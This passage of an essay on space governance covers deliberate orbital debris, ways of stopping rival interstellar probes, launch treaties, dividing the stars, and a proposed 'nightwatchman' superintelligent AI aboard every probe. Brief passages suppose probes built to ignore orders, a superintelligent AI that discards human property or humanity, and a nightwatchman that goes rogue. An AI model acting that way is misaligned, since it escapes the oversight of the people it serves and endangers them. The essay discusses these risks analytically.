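Preemption could start before a rival had any industry in space. Moorhouse examined whether someone could fill low orbit with debris to stop anyone else from leaving Earth. A rocket heading for deep space crosses the crowded altitudes in about eight minutes, and Moorhouse puts the present chance of a fatal collision at about one in two million. On pessimistic assumptions, a runaway series of accidental collisions could raise the average to 0.25 fatal collisions per launch. About 78% of rockets would still get through, so each successful launch would cost about 28% more.

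Deliberately spread debris could be much worse. If a rocket met C fatal pieces on average, its chance of getting through would be

e^(−C)

With C at 10, rivals would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance that one succeeded. Shielding that stopped 99% of the pieces would lower C to 0.1, and 90% of rockets would then get through. Better shielding therefore helps far more than extra launches. Moorhouse thinks it more likely than not that the escaping rockets would eventually have the advantage, but this depends on shields working against debris designed to defeat them, which Moorhouse is less sure about.

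Debris also spreads around the planet, so an attacker couldn't use it to block only one country's launches. Moorhouse doubts that anyone could launch enough of it quickly or secretly. Other countries would probably resist, or rush to launch their own craft before debris blocked the way. Those craft would only need to delay the attacker's, not found a self-sufficient colony. An attacker strong enough to defeat this opposition might be able to take control of Earth without the debris.

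In the discussion of *Could space debris block access to outer space*, Moorhouse says deliberate debris had seemed a very big strategic issue before the research and much less of one afterwards, and thinks there could be far better ways to block launches. Forethought's note mentions attacks on launch sites and on rockets in flight but doesn't analyse them, so its optimistic conclusion about debris doesn't show that access to space is safe in general.

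Closing orbit also wouldn't stop an actor that already had self-sufficient factories on the Moon. It would protect that actor from anyone still on Earth, so the leader has more to gain from it than its rivals do.

### Stopping the launcher or the probe

Once a rival has industry in space, the launcher is probably the easiest target, because it is large, has to work precisely, and stays behind after the probe leaves. A coilgun's shot is over in five minutes, so a rival would have to act beforehand. A laser would push the probe for a year, which gives a rival more time. If a steady push were cut off halfway, the probe would reach only 5% of light speed and take 84 years to get to Proxima instead of 42. But an array of millions of lasers could lose some and make up the difference by firing for longer.

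An array that powerful might also be able to destroy a rival's satellites, so other countries would have reason to fear it even if they had no interest in the stars. But attacking it could be just as dangerous, because its owner might have nuclear weapons. A government might decide that stopping a launch to a distant star wasn't worth a war.

A builder that relies on lasers could also lose by launching too soon. In Stone's comparison of two rivals, the one that first builds collectors around the Sun can block the other's laser beam while the other's craft is speeding up. If the craft also relied on lasers in the solar system to slow down, the stronger rival could block them decades later, and the craft would fly past Alpha Centauri.

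The argument that rivals could stop a launch is strongest for heavy probes. To build the lasers for a 500-tonne payload, the early launcher's industry would first have to double 21 times from a 100-tonne seed. A rival that started with the same seed and grew at the same rate would by then have just as much industry to use against the launch. A 30-gram replicator could leave much sooner, perhaps before the rival had built anything able to block a beam. A probe with a fusion brake or magnetic sail wouldn't need lasers to slow down at its destination, so the rival would lose its second chance to interfere.

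Catching a probe in flight would be difficult because, at 10% of light speed, it covers the distance from Earth to the Moon in 13 seconds. But a chaser that left a year later at 13% of light speed would catch up in a little over three years. The chaser wouldn't need a factory or a brake, so it could weigh one kilogram and would take hundreds of thousands of times less energy to launch than the probe.

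The chaser would have to find the probe first. By Sandberg's figures for interstellar gas, a probe with a ten-square-metre front would pick up about 140 watts of heat at that speed, not much more than a person gives off. NEO Surveyor couldn't detect that much heat from as far away as the Moon, so the chaser would have to rely on the course observed at launch. A sideways push of one metre per second would put the probe about 100,000 kilometres off that course by the time the chaser caught up.

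A rival could avoid having to find and attack the probe by overtaking it and reaching its target first. The rival would have to know the destination and build a faster probe that can stop there, but if the early probe is slow, the rival might have decades to do this.

### How much warning rivals would get

Rivals have from the moment they notice an industry until it can launch. If it grows at a steady rate, that gives

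warning time = doubling time × log₂(power at launch / power when noticed)

The table applies this to the 170-terawatt laser array, using its heat output as the measure of its size. The last column shows how much the industry would grow during a 15-month flight from Earth to the asteroid belt.

| Doubling time | Warning if noticed at 1 gigawatt | Warning if noticed at 1 terawatt | Growth during the flight |
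|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 52 years | 22 years | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 17 years | 7 years | 2.4 times |
| 1 month | 17 months | 7 months | 33,000 times |

If the industry doubled every year, governments would have time to send an inspection craft, debate the results and build something of their own. A craft sent to the belt when the industry reached a gigawatt would arrive two months before the industry could launch its probes if it doubled every month instead. By then, the site would be tens of thousands of times larger than when the craft set out.

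A telescope ten times as sensitive would add only 3.3 doubling times of warning, which is more than three years if each doubling takes a year but about 100 days if it takes a month. If a small payload needed only 100 gigawatts, rivals who noticed the site at one gigawatt would have fewer than seven doubling times to respond. If they couldn't detect the site until it reached a terawatt, they would get no warning before the launch.

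Rivals with little warning would have to act on weaker evidence. If a mine could become a launcher within months, a government that waited for trials of a sail or a brake might be too late. A government that acted sooner might threaten or attack a site that was only a mine. Rivals might also fear the industry more than the launch. In Stone's version of the Mercury model, an actor with a small head start has about five times as much energy as its rival near the end of construction, and could use that energy to destroy the rival.

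### Launching early for fear of being stopped

A builder that expects interference has less reason to wait. Suppose a probe would have a 30% chance of working if it left today and an 80% chance after five years of trials. If the builder faces a 10% risk each year of someone stopping the project, waiting gives a 47% chance of success, so it should wait. If the risk is 20% each year, waiting gives only a 26% chance, so it should launch now.

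If rivals expected the builder to skip its trials, they could no longer count on some of the clearest warning signs and might act sooner. That would raise the risk that made the builder hurry. This could happen even if neither side wanted a conflict, as long as each believed that the other might move first.

A builder that feared attack would also favour small probes, because it could launch them before it had a large industry to target. It could send a few untested ones early as insurance and keep developing a better design. If industry kept doubling yearly, though, faster probes launched years later could reach the same stars first.

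## Agreements to delay launches or put conditions on them

A builder who fears interference has a reason to launch early, and an agreement that nobody will launch yet could weaken that reason. Most proposals concentrate on the time before the first probe leaves, because control becomes much harder afterwards. A radio message sent a year after launch would reach a probe travelling at 10% of light speed within about six weeks, but a probe travelling at 99% of light speed would arrive at Proxima Centauri more than 11 months before the message. Even a message that arrived in time couldn't bring the probe home, because the probe would have only enough fuel to stop. Its builders might also have designed it to ignore orders.

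Enforcing rules at the destination would be slower still. If machines at Proxima broke a rule, the news would take over four years to reach the Solar System, and a force sent at half the speed of light would need more than eight years to get there. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) observes that between galaxies the news alone could take millions of years, and that the neighbours might prefer not to get involved. It credits Kevin Kohler with a comparison to past empires, which held together with delays of up to about three months. The delay to Proxima is about 17 times as long. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* warns that the first settlement may start a self-sustaining expansion, so one unregulated launch could lead to many unregulated colonies.

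### What current law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the main law on space. Article I lets every state explore and use space freely. Article II bars states from claiming a celestial body by use, occupation or any other means. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires "continuing supervision" of those companies. The treaty doesn't mention machines that copy themselves, so a government could probably license a replicating probe without clearly breaking it.

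The legal position after arrival is less clear. A state could do little continuing supervision when a message to the nearest star and its reply take eight and a half years. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, owners keep their property in space, including anything they build on a celestial body, so a company could own every factory on an asteroid without owning the asteroid. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state pays for damage away from Earth only if it is at fault, and nobody has settled whether a copy built at another star would count as that state's object. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) treats these two agreements as the foundation of the law on AI in space. The stricter Moon Agreement of 1979 covers only the Solar System, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

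William MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), says it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty, and describes the American position as very permissive. He expects the default to be "seizers keepers", where whoever grabs resources first keeps them. The RHC (2024), a British advisory council on regulation, warned that companies and ambitious states were already rushing to fill the gap left by slow diplomacy. Traffic management in Earth orbit is much easier to agree on than the ownership of stars, but the world still lacks a system for it, as Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) notes.

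One modest proposal, in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, is to promote an international understanding that the treaty covers seizing resources in practice as well as formally claiming them. Forethought argues that if such seizures were clearly illegal, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could.

### Staying home while people decide

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that once humanity is safe from extinction, it should take its time considering what future it wants. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes his term for this period, the Long Reflection. Launching replicating probes would settle part of the question before that reflection was finished.

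MacAskill proposes putting this idea into any new space law or treaty, through a clause that makes travel beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement or allows it only for verified scientific purposes. He thinks negotiators might accept such a clause readily, since few expect anyone to make the trip soon. He would also restrict resource grabs inside the Solar System, because otherwise one country could obey the clause and still outgrow everyone else.

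The restrictions could begin only when needed, for instance once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. That trigger works well if growth is slow, but it leaves little time if growth is fast. If the space economy doubled every month and Earth's stayed the same size, the space economy would match Earth's less than seven months after reaching 1%.

MacAskill suggests agreements that expire unless governments renew them, so that an early mistake doesn't become permanent. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. Nine years would be a very long time during an industrial explosion, so he also suggests tying expiry to the amount of computation done instead of the calendar.

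Delaying launches would put very little territory out of reach. A probe launched now could reach galaxies up to about 16 billion light years away, and the expansion of the universe reduces that limit by about one light year every year. Each year of delay therefore puts roughly one part in five billion of the reachable volume out of range. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that 10 billion galaxies are reachable, so the loss would be about two galaxies a year, or 200 over a century of deliberation.

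The greater danger is that the agreement collapses before the thinking is done. Astral Codex Ten makes this point about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between America and China. The START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, but Russia and the United States let the last one expire in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Most arms control agreements have lasted far less time than the centuries a pause might require. MacAskill himself thinks the world probably won't choose to delay large-scale use of space resources.

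Some bargains also become impossible if people wait too long. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Moorhouse, 2026) compares them to insurance, which you can't buy after lightning has struck your house. Two rivals that each had an even chance of gaining control of the stars might both prefer a guaranteed half. Once one of them was clearly ahead, it would have much less reason to share. This argues for agreeing early on roughly how to divide the stars, but the rules for using each share could still wait.

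### Dividing the stars in advance

States have previously divided territory they knew almost nothing about. *Carving up the future* gives the example of Spain and Portugal, which agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493. At the time, they had no maps of the Americas and no consensus that he had found a new continent.

According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the space governance supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes distributing tradable claims on space resources broadly among people. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone can sell, and a staged release of the resources, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. In the scenario's epilogue, another 10% goes to people who behaved altruistically. The supplement favors settling the division by rule because people who expected shares based on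 their bargaining power would spend the crucial years competing for position. A fixed allocation would also remove much of the reason to launch first, provided that somebody could enforce it.

*Contra AI 2040* objects mainly to the trading. When Russia privatised its state companies in the 1990s, it gave ordinary people vouchers. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. If the same happened with galaxies, the inequality could be permanent, and people who saw it coming might take reckless risks to get rich before the division. The post suggests either banning sales or allocating only the region within 1,000 light years now and each shell beyond it later. That region contains millions of stars but is a negligible part of the reachable universe, so almost all of the allocation could still be revised. A reader pointed out that people could copy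 themselves to collect more shares, and the reply was that the rules could count all copies of a person as one.

*On owning galaxies* objects to the whole idea, arguing that property rights are a peculiar human arrangement and that a superintelligent AI would be unlikely to preserve them, or even humanity. If so, the allocation is worthless unless people can control AI. The supplement already depends on such control, because it suggests using AI to enforce the claims.

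### A supervisor on every probe

Forethought developed that suggestion in August 2026. Every probe leaving the Solar System would carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that enforces a short code and otherwise leaves people to govern themselves. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that protects people and their property and does nothing else. The code would require colonists to respect others' property and forbid them to create suffering on an astronomical scale or do anything that could destroy the universe. (Some physicists think that a sufficiently violent event might start a collapse of empty space that spreads at the speed of light. Forethought cites Binder's estimate of a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately.)

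The nightwatchman would have to stay stronger than everyone else in its star system. It would monitor industrial growth and new AI systems, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman aboard. It could also enforce contracts between distant colonies and perhaps collect taxes. It could make decisions on the spot, unlike Barlow's probes, which would have asked Earth for permission to continue. If a legitimate authority changed the nightwatchman's code, the new version would travel outward at the speed of light.

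Forethought would exempt probes that are very slow or can't copy themselves, but admits that nobody knows where the cutoff should be. The first nightwatchman has to leave with or before the first dangerous probe, since one sent later might never catch up or might arrive too weak to take control. This matters mostly for fast probes, because slow ones are easy to overtake. The proposal also includes a pause, because people would need time to choose the code and build an AI they could trust with it.

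A bad code could last forever. It might block moral progress if it banned too much, and someone would find a way around it if it banned too little or were too easy to change. Forethought answers that a short code locks in less than the alternatives, such as an AI that makes every important decision, and that people should settle the final version only after long reflection. A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* also wanted experiments, in which people's resources inside the Solar System would grow tenfold at a time, with a pause after each step to see what went wrong. The reader counted about eight steps to a full share of a Dyson swarm, but going from today's energy use to the Sun's whole output takes 13 tenfold steps.

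If every nightwatchman had the same design, one flaw could ruin every colony at once. Using different designs would limit the damage but raise the chance that at least one was faulty. If each design had a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, a single design would carry a 1% risk of losing every colony, while ten independent designs would carry about a 10% risk of losing some of them. Using several designs makes sense when the harm from a failure stays in one system, but not when a single rogue system can destroy all the others. Even if failures were independent, each nightwatchman's lifetime risk of failure would have to be below about one in 140,000 to give a 90% chance that no system among the 15,000 stars within 100 light years ever went rogue.

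Surveillance might have to cover every large industrial site in every system. Forethought replies that the monitoring could be narrow, with strict checks for weapons that could destroy the universe and looser ones for minor offences such as unpaid taxes. The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had permanently separated the galaxies, although that would end the protection against suffering. Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without a guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce the code and nothing more, and no such guarantee exists for any advanced AI today.

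### Will AI make early rules irrelevant?

One critic thinks work on space governance can wait. Commenting on *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, a summary of Forethought's research, the critic reasons that if AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, ten years of this work will take one year after such AI arrives. The critic adds that if people can't trust AI to help with the rules, they should work on making it trustworthy.

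Stone replies that AI could speed up technology without settling political disputes. People might ignore its advice, or several rival AI systems might serve different owners. Whoever then held the launch sites, fuel depots, lunar poles and asteroids would have an advantage that good advice couldn't remove. New institutions would probably grow out of the existing ones, and sensors and interceptors already in space would be hard to dislodge. Rules made now can influence who builds and holds this infrastructure.

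The critic answered that if early advantages in space become permanent, so will dictatorships and every other inequality on Earth, which makes AI itself the problem to work on. That is a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't show that waiting a year is harmless. If industry doubled every month, a one-year lead could be decisive. Stone's argument also depends on when AI arrives, because there will be little infrastructure in space to fight over around 2030, but there could be a great deal by 2060.

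Stone estimates that the equivalent of about three people work full time on space governance with the long-term future in mind. In *Space governance*, 80,000 Hours considers the route to making a real difference in this field much less clear than in the areas it recommends most.

### What rivals would have to check, and how fast

MacAskill sees room for cooperation between America and China because they would face the same choice repeatedly. The United States could promise to limit how many power stations it builds each year, China could watch and do the same, and either could stop complying if the other cheated. A launch is different because once a fleet has left, the cheater has what it wanted, and punishment at home won't bring the fleet back. An agreement on launches therefore has to control the slow, visible steps that come before them.

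One such step is the growth of industry in space. Suppose a treaty capped each country's industry there at a fraction of the 170 million tonnes needed for the lasers that could launch a 500-tonne payload at 10% of light speed. If a country broke the cap, the others would have this long to notice, agree on a response and carry it out:

| Cap | Doubling every 3 years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
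| A tenth of the launcher's mass | 10 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |
| A thousandth (170,000 tonnes) | 30 years | 10 years | 10 months |
| A millionth (170 tonnes) | 60 years | 20 years | 20 months |

With monthly doublings, even a cap that allowed little more than one of NASA's 100-tonne seed factories would give less than two years' warning. A country can leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice, which would use up more than half of that time. Flights from Earth could also take too long, so inspectors or sealed instruments would have to be stationed at each site. Limiting the growth rate might help more than lowering the cap. Plan A's limit of one doubling a year would make every response time in the last column 12 times longer.

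Hidden factories are harder to deal with than hidden computers. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that America and China could locate 98.5% of the world's AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to become dangerous. The hidden stock of chips couldn't grow much because the two countries would also control the chip factories, but a hidden factory that copied itself could keep growing. If it started with 1.5% as much industry as everyone else was allowed, it would catch up after about six doublings, or six months at one doubling a month.

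The same control over chips could restrain industry in space as long as that industry imported its electronics. Inspectors could count the chips leaving Earth, which would be far easier than searching the asteroid belt. They would lose this check once a factory in space could make its own chips, so a treaty might require permission before any industry in space reaches full material closure.

Counting tonnes wouldn't stop a 30-gram replicator, which a laser built for scientific flybys could launch. Inspectors would have to examine every payload at every such laser, and MacAskill's exception for science would need a strict definition. A workable definition might allow only craft with no means of slowing down, because a probe must stop to settle anywhere. If treaties later allowed supervised settlers, inspectors could use a checksum to confirm that each probe carried the agreed nightwatchman.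 Showing that the nightwatchman was safe would require much stronger evidence than a checksum.
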